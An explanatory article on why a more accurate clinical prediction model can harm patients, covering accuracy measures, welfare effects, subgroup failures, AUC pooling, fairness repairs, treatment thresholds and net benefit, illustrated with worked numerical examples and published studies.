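# Why a more accurate clinical prediction model can lead to worse patient outcomes than a less accurate one

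## Clinical prediction models, their accuracy and their effect on patients

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Researchers usually judge a model by the average accuracy of its estimates, but a model affects patients mainly by changing decisions about their treatment. A model that is more accurate on average can therefore be worse for patients if it leads to worse decisions for those whom a wrong decision would harm most.

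### From old records to a treatment decision

Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient already has a condition, and prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen later. *Improving Health Care with Clinical Prediction Models* (Smits, van Kuijk and Wynants, 2026) gives QRISK3 as an example of a prognostic model. It estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and family doctors use estimates like this when deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

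Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built QRISK3 from the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 English general practices (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). None had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the start. The records included each patient's characteristics and whether they later developed the disease. The researchers used regression to find the weight for each characteristic that made the predicted risks best fit those outcomes, with separate equations for women and men. They then tested the equations on 2.67 million patients at 328 other practices. Machine-learning models use more flexible fitting procedures, but they are also fitted to the outcomes of earlier patients.

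A predicted risk affects a patient only if someone acts on it. Clinicians usually do this by using a treatment threshold, the predicted risk at which the decision changes. Suppose a model puts a 60-year-old man's ten-year risk at 12%. In *Lipid-lowering treatment for primary prevention*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, sets the threshold at 10%, so his doctor offers him a statin. If another model had put his risk at 8%, the doctor might well have offered only advice about diet and exercise.

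The threshold is part of a treatment policy, the written or implicit rule for which patients get treatment. In practice, the threshold alone doesn't determine who is treated. Some patients above it decline the drug. Draft NICE guidance reported by Pulse Today, a news outlet for British family doctors, let doctors consider a statin for patients below it who wanted one or whose risk the score might understate. It is therefore more realistic to describe a policy by the chance that a certain kind of patient gets treatment than to divide patients cleanly into treated and untreated.

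### Measures of accuracy

"Accurate" can mean several things, which a single set of patients can illustrate. ADNEX is a diagnostic model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports its results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Under the commonly recommended threshold, women with an estimated probability of at least 10% would have advanced surgery, and the rest would have a more conservative operation. Of the 578 women at or above the threshold, 414 had malignant tumours (true positives) and 164 had benign ones (false positives). Of the 316 below it, 296 had benign tumours (true negatives) and 20 had malignant ones (false negatives).

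| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Share classified correctly | Patients on the right side of the threshold, out of all patients | (414 + 296) / 894 = 79% |
| Sensitivity | Of patients who have the outcome, the share at or above the threshold | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | Of patients who do not have the outcome, the share below the threshold | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Discrimination (AUC, or C-statistic) | The chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | 0.91, so the malignant tumour has the higher score in 91 of 100 random pairs |
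| Calibration | Agreement between predicted and observed risk: of patients given a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome | The estimates add up to about 353 cancers and there were 434, so ADNEX set risks too low for these women |
| Brier score | The average squared gap between the estimated probability and what happened (1 or 0); lower is better | An estimate of 0.8 adds 0.04 if the tumour is malignant and 0.64 if it is benign |

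Sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients classified correctly all depend on the threshold. The Brier score and calibration use the estimated probabilities, while AUC uses only their order. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate AUC's limitation by imagining every ADNEX estimate divided by 100. The AUC would stay at 0.91 because the women's ranking would not change, but no estimate would exceed 1%, so no woman with cancer would have the advanced operation.

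Brier scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on how common the outcome is. If a model gives every patient the average risk, its Brier score is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and about 0.01 when 1% do. The second score looks excellent, even though the model ignores all differences between patients.

The measures can also disagree about whether a model has improved. Because ADNEX set risks too low in this group, Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, adjusting its estimates to fit the observed risks. This did not change the order of the estimates, so the AUC could not change. The Brier score improved, but the share classified correctly fell because the corrected estimates moved more women with benign tumours above the 10% threshold, along with some of the missed cancers. Claims that one model is more accurate than another should therefore include the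 measure used.

All of these measures are averages over the patients in a test set. Each of the 894 women counts equally toward the share classified correctly, so a missed cancer lowers it as much as an unnecessarily extensive operation does, though the missed cancer is typically the graver error. AUC is an average over pairs of patients, here 434 times 460, or just under 200,000. Calibration is also an average. If a model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients, and half of them have a true risk of 5% and the other half 15%, the model is well calibrated at 10% even though its prediction is wrong for every patient in the group. Van Calster and colleagues define a stricter standard, under which predicted and observed risk agree for every combination of patient characteristics, but they consider it unachievable in practice.

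### The welfare effect

The welfare effect of a model is the change in patients' outcomes, benefits less harms, that its use causes. Three quantities are enough to write it down. Sort patients into types, and let x stand for a type, for instance women of 70 with diabetes and normal blood pressure. Then let

- p0(x) be the chance that a patient of type x gets the treatment now,
- pf(x) be that chance once doctors use model f,
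- t(x) be the treatment effect for type x, the average difference between such a patient's outcome with treatment and without it, after subtracting side effects and other harms.

Suppose patients of type x have an average outcome of b(x) when nobody treats them. If a fraction p of them gets treatment, their average outcome is b(x) + p · t(x). Bringing in the model moves p from p0(x) to pf(x) and leaves b(x) alone, so b(x) cancels when one subtracts the old average from the new. What remains, averaged over the whole population with each type counted according to its size, is

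**welfare effect of f = average of (pf(x) − p0(x)) · t(x).**

NICE estimates, according to Pulse Today, that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 of them avoid heart disease or a stroke. For this group, t(x) is therefore about 0.02 events avoided per person, before subtracting side effects. If a new model led doctors to treat 40% of the group instead of 10%, the welfare effect would be 0.3 × 0.02, or six events avoided per 1,000 people.

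A model harms a type of patient when it makes doctors use a helpful treatment less often or a harmful one more often. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove this for the simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, where a model harms a group exactly when it takes away a treatment that helps the group or introduces one that hurts it. This condition does not depend on how well the model predicted outcomes in past data.

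For a choice between two models, current care drops out as well:

**welfare effect of model 2 over model 1 = average of (p2(x) − p1(x)) · t(x).**

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the two models lead to the same treatment for 950. With model 2, 40 patients receive treatment that they would not receive with model 1, which lowers each one's chance of dying by 2 percentage points. Another 10 patients no longer receive treatment that would have lowered their chance of dying by 30 points. Switching to model 2 therefore prevents 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 deaths but causes 10 × 0.30 = 3, a net increase of 2.2 expected deaths per 1,000 patients. Better predictions for the other 950 patients don't affect this total because their treatment stays the same. For example, correcting a predicted risk from 30% to 60% can greatly improve accuracy, but it changes nobody's treatment if the treatment threshold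 is 10%.

Only patients whose treatment differs count, then, and each counts in proportion to the stakes. Neither weight enters an accuracy measure. To compute an AUC or a Brier score one needs the predictions and the outcomes, and nothing in either calculation registers whether a prediction altered a decision or how much the treatment would have helped. Sensitivity and specificity come somewhat closer, since they at least refer to the threshold where the decision changes. Still, a patient whom the model correctly places above the line may gain a great deal from treatment, or nothing. (Net benefit, a measure that subtracts weighted false positives from true positives, brings in part of what is missing.)

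The formula assumes that the patients of each type whose treatment changes are typical of that type, which can fail if doctors select patients using signs that are not in the records. It also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This is a standard assumption, which Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) include in their account of how predictions feed into decisions in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, but it would be a poor one for an infectious disease. The formula also omits the value of knowing one's prognosis, which Smits and colleagues consider a legitimate purpose of a model even when no treatment decision depends on it. Even allowing for these limitations, a more accurate model does not necessarily make patients better off.

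The same predictions can have different effects depending on what people do with them. Neves and Marsh (2021), in *Modelling the Impact of AI Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, simulated a diagnostic model with an AUC of 0.84 alongside a fairly good doctor, for a disease that 30% of patients had. They gave each result a value that combined patients' outcomes with the cost of consultations. In one arrangement, the model sent home the patients it rated free of disease, and the doctor saw the rest. The total value fell at all five thresholds they tried, although they had thought it obvious that this arrangement would help. A sick patient was diagnosed only if both the model and the doctor detected the disease, and each missed some cases. In another arrangement, the model confirmed disease in the patients it was surest about and passed the others to the doctor, and the value rose at all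 five thresholds. The costs and benefits were invented, so the sizes of these changes mean little, but the difference in direction is still informative because the model's AUC was 0.84 throughout.

### Validation and impact

A validation study measures how well a model predicts, preferably for patients from a different place or period than those used to develop it. An impact study tests whether using the model improves decisions or outcomes compared with usual care. Even a large and careful validation study cannot show whether using the model brings these improvements. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues point out in *From algorithms to action* (2022) that a validation study normally measures accuracy while doctors treat patients as they always have, whereas the model is introduced to change how they treat some patients.

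As early as 1995, the medical informatician Jeremy Wyatt and the statistician Douglas Altman discussed why doctors used so few of the hundreds of models appearing every year, in a short *BMJ* commentary called *Prognostic models*. They asked for evidence of accuracy, and remarked that a low error rate was not enough because missed events and false alarms have different consequences for patients. They also asked for separate evidence of clinical effectiveness. They argued that a model needed controlled trials just as a drug did, since nobody would prescribe a drug on laboratory tests alone, but they could point to only a few such trials of models.

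Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing such models by 2024. In their random sample of 109 articles on regression models, 80% reported discrimination but only 28% reported calibration, so many readers could not have told whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually had the outcome.

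Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, tracked what happened to the models in the same 109 articles. After publication, 18 of the articles (17%) had a model externally validated, and one had a model's impact assessed. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a trial that randomises groups of clinicians is expensive and, as Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) observe in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, there are far too many models to give each one a large trial. Arshi and colleagues also surveyed the developers and received replies about 34 of the articles. For 17 of these, the developers reported that clinicians had used the model in practice. Only four of those 17 had an external validation after publication, and none had a published impact study.

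## How a model gains average accuracy while failing a small group

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for detecting a disease, and its doctors treat every patient the chosen model flags. Of its 1,000 patients, 900 belong to group A, which has 180 cases of the disease. Treating 50 of these cases saves one life on average. The other 100 patients belong to group B, which has 40 cases. The disease is much more dangerous for them, and treating two cases saves one life on average. These numbers are invented.

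| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity in A | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| Cases found in A, of 180 | 126 | 153 |
| Healthy patients correctly left untreated in A, of 720 | 576 | 648 |
| Sensitivity and specificity in B | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Cases found in B, of 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Healthy patients correctly left untreated in B, of 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Patients classified correctly | 786 (78.6%) | 869 (86.9%) |
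| Lives saved | 126 × 0.02 + 36 × 0.5 = 20.5 | 153 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.5 = 13.1 |

The new model classifies 83 more patients correctly than the old one but saves about 7.5 fewer lives. A validation report on all 1,000 patients would not reveal this harm, because overall sensitivity rises from 74% to 79% and overall specificity from 80% to 89%. Even if the new model missed every case in B, it would still classify 84.9% of patients correctly, well above the old model's accuracy.

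The new model finds 27 more cases in A and 16 fewer in B. Ignoring any harm from false alarms, it is better only if the benefit of treating a case in B is less than 27/16, or about 1.7, times the benefit of treating a case in A. In the example the benefit in B is 25 times that in A, but a ratio of 2 would be enough to make the more accurate model worse.

False alarms can shift this break-even point, since the new model also spares 72 healthy patients in A an unnecessary treatment. With the stakes in the example, avoiding these treatments would make up for the losses in B only if each one caused more than 0.10 deaths on average, and nobody would give group A such a dangerous treatment. When the stakes are closer to equal, a much smaller harm from false alarms can determine which model leads to better outcomes.

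Maximising accuracy involves a judgement that everyone's correct predictions matter equally, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Giving some people's predictions more weight may reduce accuracy only slightly. In an experiment on predicting Americans' incomes, *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) assigned people different simulated values for a correct prediction and fitted models to maximise the total value, or welfare. Welfare rose considerably for a relatively small loss of accuracy, even when the values varied widely. The task wasn't medical, but the same arithmetic applies in the hospital, where the 16 lost cases in B make up only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

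### Training on average loss

A model can become more accurate on average but less accurate for a small group without anyone intending it. Fitting a model usually means choosing the weights that minimise its average loss, a penalty for bad predictions, over the training patients. Each patient counts equally, so a change that slightly improves predictions for 90% of patients can lower the average loss even if it makes predictions much worse for the other 10%. This trade-off doesn't arise if the model is flexible enough and has enough data to fit every group separately, but most models have to share at least some weights between groups.

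*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people. The 25 young men and 25 old women all have the outcome, and the 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A model that knows neither age nor sex does best by predicting "no" for everyone, which produces 50 errors. A second model adds some points for being young and some for being female. If either trait alone lifts a person over the threshold, both together must do so too, so this model cannot be right about all four groups. It makes the fewest errors by getting the smallest group, the young women, wrong. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are young women, for whom the first model was right every time.

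A milder version appears in their data on sleep apnoea. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 1,152 people, once with age group and sex as inputs and once without. Including these inputs reduced the overall error rate in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These groups are small, so the increases amount to about three more women and one or two more men misclassified.

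The researchers then tested models on held-out patients from six clinical datasets. They checked whether any group would have received better predictions from a model without the group attributes, or by reporting a different group's attributes. With standard logistic regression, in four of the six datasets, at least one group would have had a significantly lower error rate under one of these alternatives. Average error hardly improved in most of these comparisons, however, so the results mainly show that extra information can hurt a group. They are weaker evidence that this happens while average accuracy improves.

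Two of their results do show overall error falling while error rises for a small group. In a dataset of 7,797 patients, fitting a separate model to each combination of HIV status and age group reduced the overall error rate by 0.4 percentage points but increased errors by 10% among HIV-positive patients over 30. Separate models avoid the problem of shared weights, but the model for a small group has few patients to learn from. In the other result, from 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicted death lowered overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was "other".

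### Adding more patients to the training data

Training on more data sometimes solves this problem, but the extra patients usually come from somewhere else. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding records from another hospital. For each of 12 American hospitals in eICU, a large intensive-care database, they trained a model on 1,000 of the hospital's patients and tested it on 400 others. Then they added 1,000 more patients, either from one of the other hospitals or from the same one, and trained the model again.

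At one hospital, extra data from any source raised overall accuracy. Accuracy also rose for White and Black patients, but it fell almost every time for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". For Black patients, data from the best sources raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, and data from the worst lowered it by 4.1.

The same pattern appeared when predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. Adding elective admissions to the training data for urgent admissions raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered it by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. The drop is weak evidence because the data on urgent admissions include only 16 Hispanic patients, so one changed prediction would move their accuracy by at least 6 points in any single test. The overall gain is also larger than the gain in any ethnic group, which is impossible within one set of patients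 and presumably comes from averaging over several splits of the data. The eICU result rests on more patients, but still not many, since the "other" group at that hospital would supply about 21 of the 400 test patients.

Tan and colleagues also offer a general explanation for why adding data from another hospital can help some groups and hurt others. Suppose a model flags 30% of a group in which only 10% have the outcome. At least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, however well it ranks the patients. Adding patients from a hospital where the outcome is more common can lead the model to flag more people, which helps groups it had flagged too rarely and hurts groups it had flagged too often. In the eICU experiments, accuracy for a group tended to fall when the added data widened the gap between the group's predicted and actual outcome rates. Adding more patients from the group,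 or from a hospital similar to the target, did not reliably help.

### What a pooled AUC rewards

AUC does not depend on a threshold, but it can hide poor performance in a small group in another way. Suppose 900 patients in group A each have a 5% risk and 100 patients in group B each have a 40% risk, so the expected numbers of cases are 45 and 40. A score based only on a patient's group gives everyone in B the same high value and everyone in A the same low one. Its AUC is the proportion of all case and non-case pairs in which the case scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

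| Case from | Non-case from | Number of pairs | Share of pairs | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 45 × 855 = 38,475 | 49.5% | 0.5 |
| B | B | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| B | A | 40 × 855 = 34,200 | 44.0% | 1 |
| A | B | 45 × 60 = 2,700 | 3.5% | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 0.70, although the score's AUC within each group is 0.50, no better than guessing. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proves that an overall AUC always splits into rankings within groups and rankings across them, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the weights for two groups. The small group has little effect on the pooled AUC because only 3.1% of the pairs lie entirely within B. A model that went from ranking B's patients perfectly to ranking them at random would lose only about 0.015 of pooled AUC, and a slight improvement in A could offset that loss.

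In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) tested QRISK3, the heart-risk model used in England, on 494,865 women aged 25 to 84. The C-statistic was 0.863 overall, but within age groups it was 0.765 at ages 25 to 44, 0.708 at 45 to 64, 0.641 at 65 to 74 and 0.613 at 75 to 84. Much of the overall figure comes from ranking older women as higher risk than younger ones. That ranking is correct, since age is the strongest predictor of cardiovascular disease, but it is of little help to a doctor deciding which of two 78-year-olds has more to gain from a statin.

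Reporting AUC separately for each group can still miss errors. A model could set every risk in group B far too low without changing B's AUC, just as dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns against comparing groups by AUC because the comparison ignores how often a case in one group ranks above a non-case in another.

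### Groups that no one has labelled

Often the records don't show which group a patient belongs to. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem hidden stratification. A training label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a model can do well on the label overall while missing one of these kinds. The researchers looked for such differences by having people label the finer categories, inspecting the model's errors and using an algorithm to group similar images, and they found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

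In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied the algorithmic approach to a set of 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and tested it on 22,281 images. The model classified 87% of them correctly, with a sensitivity of 0.47. An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 clusters, using visual features from a general-purpose image model and the cardiomegaly model's predictions.

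| Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Cluster associated with heavier men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Cluster associated with support devices such as tubes | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Cluster associated with negative predictions | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

In these three clusters, the model was more accurate than average but missed at least 83% of the enlarged hearts. This is possible because enlarged hearts are uncommon in these clusters. If 8% of a group have a condition, a model that never reports it is right 92% of the time. In groups the researchers defined by recorded facts such as sex, age and race, the model missed between 40% and 61% of enlarged hearts, so an ordinary audit of such groups would not have found miss rates as high as those in the clusters.

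The extreme figures are partly a product of the method, however. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the clusters, so it could group images with low predicted scores, and few cases in such a cluster can reach the threshold. A cluster at the other extreme had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, as one would expect if the algorithm had grouped images with high scores. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could review X-rays of heavier men themselves instead of relying on the model. The cluster may well contain a real problem, but male sex and high body mass index do not identify it. Sensitivity was 0.48 for men as a whole and 0.47 for patients with a body mass index above 40, about the same as for all patients.

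One cluster contained many patients with pacemakers, and the researchers retrained the model with a method that minimises error in the worst-performing group instead of average error. On pacemaker images, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes several related methods. Some need fewer group labels, for instance because they give more weight to patients for whom a first model predicted poorly, but they typically assume that someone can at least approximately identify the groups that matter.

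### Models with similar scores that disagree about patients

A hospital may also have to choose between several models with about the same average accuracy. The choice can still matter, because the models may fail different patients.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models of similar accuracy disagree. It compared 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four neural-network designs. The 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Except for two models for abdominal scans, no model's accuracy differed significantly from that of the best in its set. Even so, the share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on the random starting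 weights.

Some of the statistically indistinguishable models may really have been worse than others, though, since accuracy in one of the breast ultrasound sets varied by up to 16 percentage points. In the same study, when a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 points, as happened for breast ultrasound and for retinal scans, the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by about 10 to 13 points. When the larger network did not improve accuracy, overall agreement changed little, but the models disagreed on partly different images.

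Models built from ordinary medical records disagree in the same way. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, an English study of heart-risk prediction, found that different modelling choices barely changed the C-statistic but considerably changed individual patients' predicted risks. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared models whose settings had been tuned to different performance measures. Many gave very different individual probabilities, though they agreed on the classification of more than 70% of patients. Whether the disagreement about the other patients matters depends on who they are and how much they would gain from treatment.

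*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examines whether such disagreements concentrate in particular groups. Adu Bonsu trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a logistic regression to predict deaths in intensive care, then compared their AUCs in 158 prespecified groups using 50,650 test admissions. The difference was clearly larger than 0.05 in nine groups, eight of which were groups of patients with a cardiac diagnosis. Both models underestimated mortality among the tenth of cardiac patients they each placed at highest risk, the logistic regression by more. The random forest predicted 45% mortality in its highest-risk tenth and 54% died, while the logistic regression predicted 25% in its own and 40% died.

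These two models had overall AUCs of 0.802 and 0.753, a wider gap than the 0.02 limit Adu Bonsu set for calling models comparable. His result shows that one model's disadvantage can be especially large in a particular group, but not that two equally accurate models would differ as much on cardiac patients. When he compared five models, 67 of the 158 groups had at least one pair that differed by more than the floor, but again not all five were comparable overall.

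### Gaps that case mix can explain

A difference in performance between two groups does not by itself show that a model is failing one of them. Suppose a model gives every patient exactly the right risk, either 5% or 20%, and doctors treat patients whose risk is 10% or higher. Of 1,000 younger patients, 900 have the lower risk and 100 the higher, so 45 + 20 = 65 of them will have the outcome. The model flags the 100 higher-risk patients, who include 20 of the 65 cases, so its sensitivity is 31%. Of 1,000 older patients, half have each risk, and the model catches 100 of 125 cases, or 80%. Sensitivity differs by 49 points even though every patient's risk is correct and patients with the same risk get the same treatment whatever their age.

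*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, with unlimited and representative data, will generally perform unequally when groups differ in their mix of patients. The researchers propose weighting the whole population to match a group's mix of characteristics, then comparing the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in the group itself. If the two agree, the mix explains the gap. In their tests on American census data, the mix accounted for much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income, but generally not when predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

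Pfohl and colleagues point out that this check can miss a bad model. If the outcome depends on patients' characteristics in the same way in every group, even a very bad model will pass as long as it ignores group membership, just as the best possible model does. Suppose older patients are rare in the training data and the model predicts poorly for them. Weighting the population towards older patients reproduces the poor performance, which then appears to come from the age mix rather than from a fault in the model.

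Their argument matters a great deal for studies that compare one group with another, including the search for hidden clusters in chest X-rays, but much less for comparisons of two models in the same patients. In the opening example, sensitivity in group B falls from 0.90 to 0.50 among the same 40 cases, so differences between groups A and B can't explain the drop. Anyone who suspects that a more accurate model is harming a small group should therefore first compare the old and new models within that group.

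### Too few patients to tell

Either kind of comparison needs enough patients. With 40 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 0.50 has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing this to 1.5 points takes 4,000 cases, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for comparing the effects of alternative prediction models on different groups.

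Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated data in which they knew the true differences between groups. A standard test detected a true 5-point difference in error rates only 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. In their synthetic hospital data, the typical group had 308 test patients. Error rates differed by 11 points between age groups on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases, because the smallest age group had too few cases for the audit to detect a difference below about 33 points. Although these figures come from a simulation, a real audit may also find no significant difference only because a group was too small.

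Comparing models on small groups can also produce false alarms. In simulations of groups of 25 patients where the models did not differ, Adu Bonsu's method reported a difference in 61% of runs. He also ranked real groups by vulnerability, which combined model disagreement and death rate, but the ranking was almost unrelated to the size of the disagreements in a second set of patients (a correlation of 0.03). Only 57 of the 156 groups for which he could do the calculation had enough patients for a reliable comparison, and none of the groups defined by three characteristics did. This is a problem because describing the patients with the most at stake more precisely leaves fewer of them to compare.

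An audit also relies on the recorded outcome, so it can miss errors that come from the outcome itself, as with models that used the cost of care as a measure of illness.

### Why equal error rates are a poor repair

If an audit finds a gap, requiring the model to have the same error rates in every group can make treatment worse. For the younger and older patients above, doctors could equalize sensitivity by lowering it from 80% to 31% among the older patients, but they would have to withhold treatment from about 308 of the 500 people with a 20% risk. They could instead raise it from 31% to 80% among the younger patients, but they would have to treat 640 people whose risk is 5%, half the treatment threshold.

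Researchers have seen similar losses in clinical data. *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises experiments on three large datasets with outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission. Training models to reduce differences between demographic groups lowered their performance on several measures and could make predictions worse for everyone. The brief concludes that no technical fix for unfairness avoids a loss of accuracy, but this is too sweeping because it depends on how unfairness is defined. When a model underestimates one group's risk, correcting the estimates can make the model both fairer and more accurate.

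Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a statin study by Agata Foryciarz and colleagues, who used data on more than 25,000 patients aged 40 to 79, divided into Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They recalibrated one model so that predicted risks matched observed risks in each group, and trained another to have similar error rates across the groups. The model with similar error rates would have led to more under-prescribing and over-prescribing. The recalibrated model fitted the treatment guideline better, but its error rates still differed between groups, and recalibration becomes less dependable as the groups get smaller.

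Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest another repair, which is to give each group whichever available model predicts best for it. This doesn't affect the other groups. For both groups of men with kidney injury whose predictions had become worse, the best model was one trained only on patients from their own group. Compared with the model without race and sex, it lowered error by 15.6 percentage points for Black men and by 1.3 points for men whose recorded race was "other". The hospital described at the start would use the new model for A and the old one for B. It would then classify 88.5% of patients correctly and save 21.1 lives, more on both counts than with either model alone. It would need to know that B exists, recognise B's members when they arrive, and have enough cases to be confident that the old model is better for them. Since the stakes are so much higher for B, the hospital would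 also do better to choose B's model by how much harm its errors cause than by how many it makes, for example by calculating net benefit within the group.

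## Why accuracy at the treatment threshold matters more than accuracy overall

Even very large prediction errors can be harmless. Suppose doctors give a drug to every patient whose estimated risk is at least 10%, and 10% is the right threshold. Now suppose a model gets the risk wrong for three patients.

| True risk | Estimated risk | Addition to the expected Brier score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
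| 12% | 60% | 0.230 | None, since the patient should get the drug and does |
| 12% | 9% | 0.001 | The patient misses a drug with a small expected benefit |
| 30% | 9% | 0.044 | The patient misses a drug with ten times that expected benefit |

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives the general rule. An error causes no expected loss if the estimate and the true risk are on the same side of the threshold. If they are on opposite sides, the expected loss is proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold, however far off the estimate is. The Brier score depends instead on the distance between the estimate and the true risk, which is why the harmless error in the table adds the most to it.

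### How the threshold follows from the stakes

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the outcome, or will have it without treatment, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not. For a patient with risk p, treatment has an expected benefit of p · B and an expected harm of (1 − p) · H. It is worthwhile when

**p · B > (1 − p) · H, which means p > H / (H + B).**

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, pt. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it this way, and Dominitz and Manski trace the formula to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. It follows that pt / (1 − pt) = H / B, so the odds at the threshold are the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the benefit of a necessary one.

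For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the usual threshold of 10% implies that advanced surgery does nine times as much good for a woman with cancer as it does harm to a woman without it. Clinicians from different countries did not all agree on this ratio. The thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% (19 to 1) to 40% (1.5 to 1), according to Van Calster and colleagues.

Some researchers choose a threshold statistically, for instance by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly makes the prevalence the best threshold. In the ADNEX data, where 49% of the women had cancer, using that threshold would mean counting an unnecessarily extensive operation as about as bad as a missed cancer.

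### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the same ratio to score models. Their measure, net benefit, is

**net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · pt/(1 − pt),**

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The unit is one true positive per patient. This is the welfare effect of using the model rather than treating no one, on the assumption that every treated patient with the outcome gains B and every other treated patient loses H, with the total divided by B.

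Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a hospital can choose between two models that give a yes-or-no answer.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms, of 900 healthy patients | 40 | 200 |
| Patients classified correctly | 92% | 79% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.060 − 0.040/9 = 0.056 | 0.090 − 0.200/9 = 0.068 |
| Net benefit at a 50% threshold | 0.060 − 0.040 = 0.020 | 0.090 − 0.200 = −0.110 |

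Per 1,000 patients, Q finds 30 more cases than P but also produces 160 more false alarms. At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms do as much harm as one found case does good, so the extra false alarms cancel out about 18 of the 30 cases. Q is still ahead by the equivalent of 12 cases, although it classifies 130 fewer patients correctly. The two models are equal at a threshold of about 16%, where the odds are 30/160, and P is better above that.

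At a 50% threshold, P leads by 0.13 in net benefit, the same as its lead in the share of patients classified correctly. The two leads match because a 50% threshold gives both kinds of error equal weight, and net benefit then differs from the share classified correctly only by a constant that is the same for every model. Choosing a model by the share it classifies correctly therefore amounts to assuming a 50% threshold, but few doctors would wait for a 50% chance of cancer before acting.

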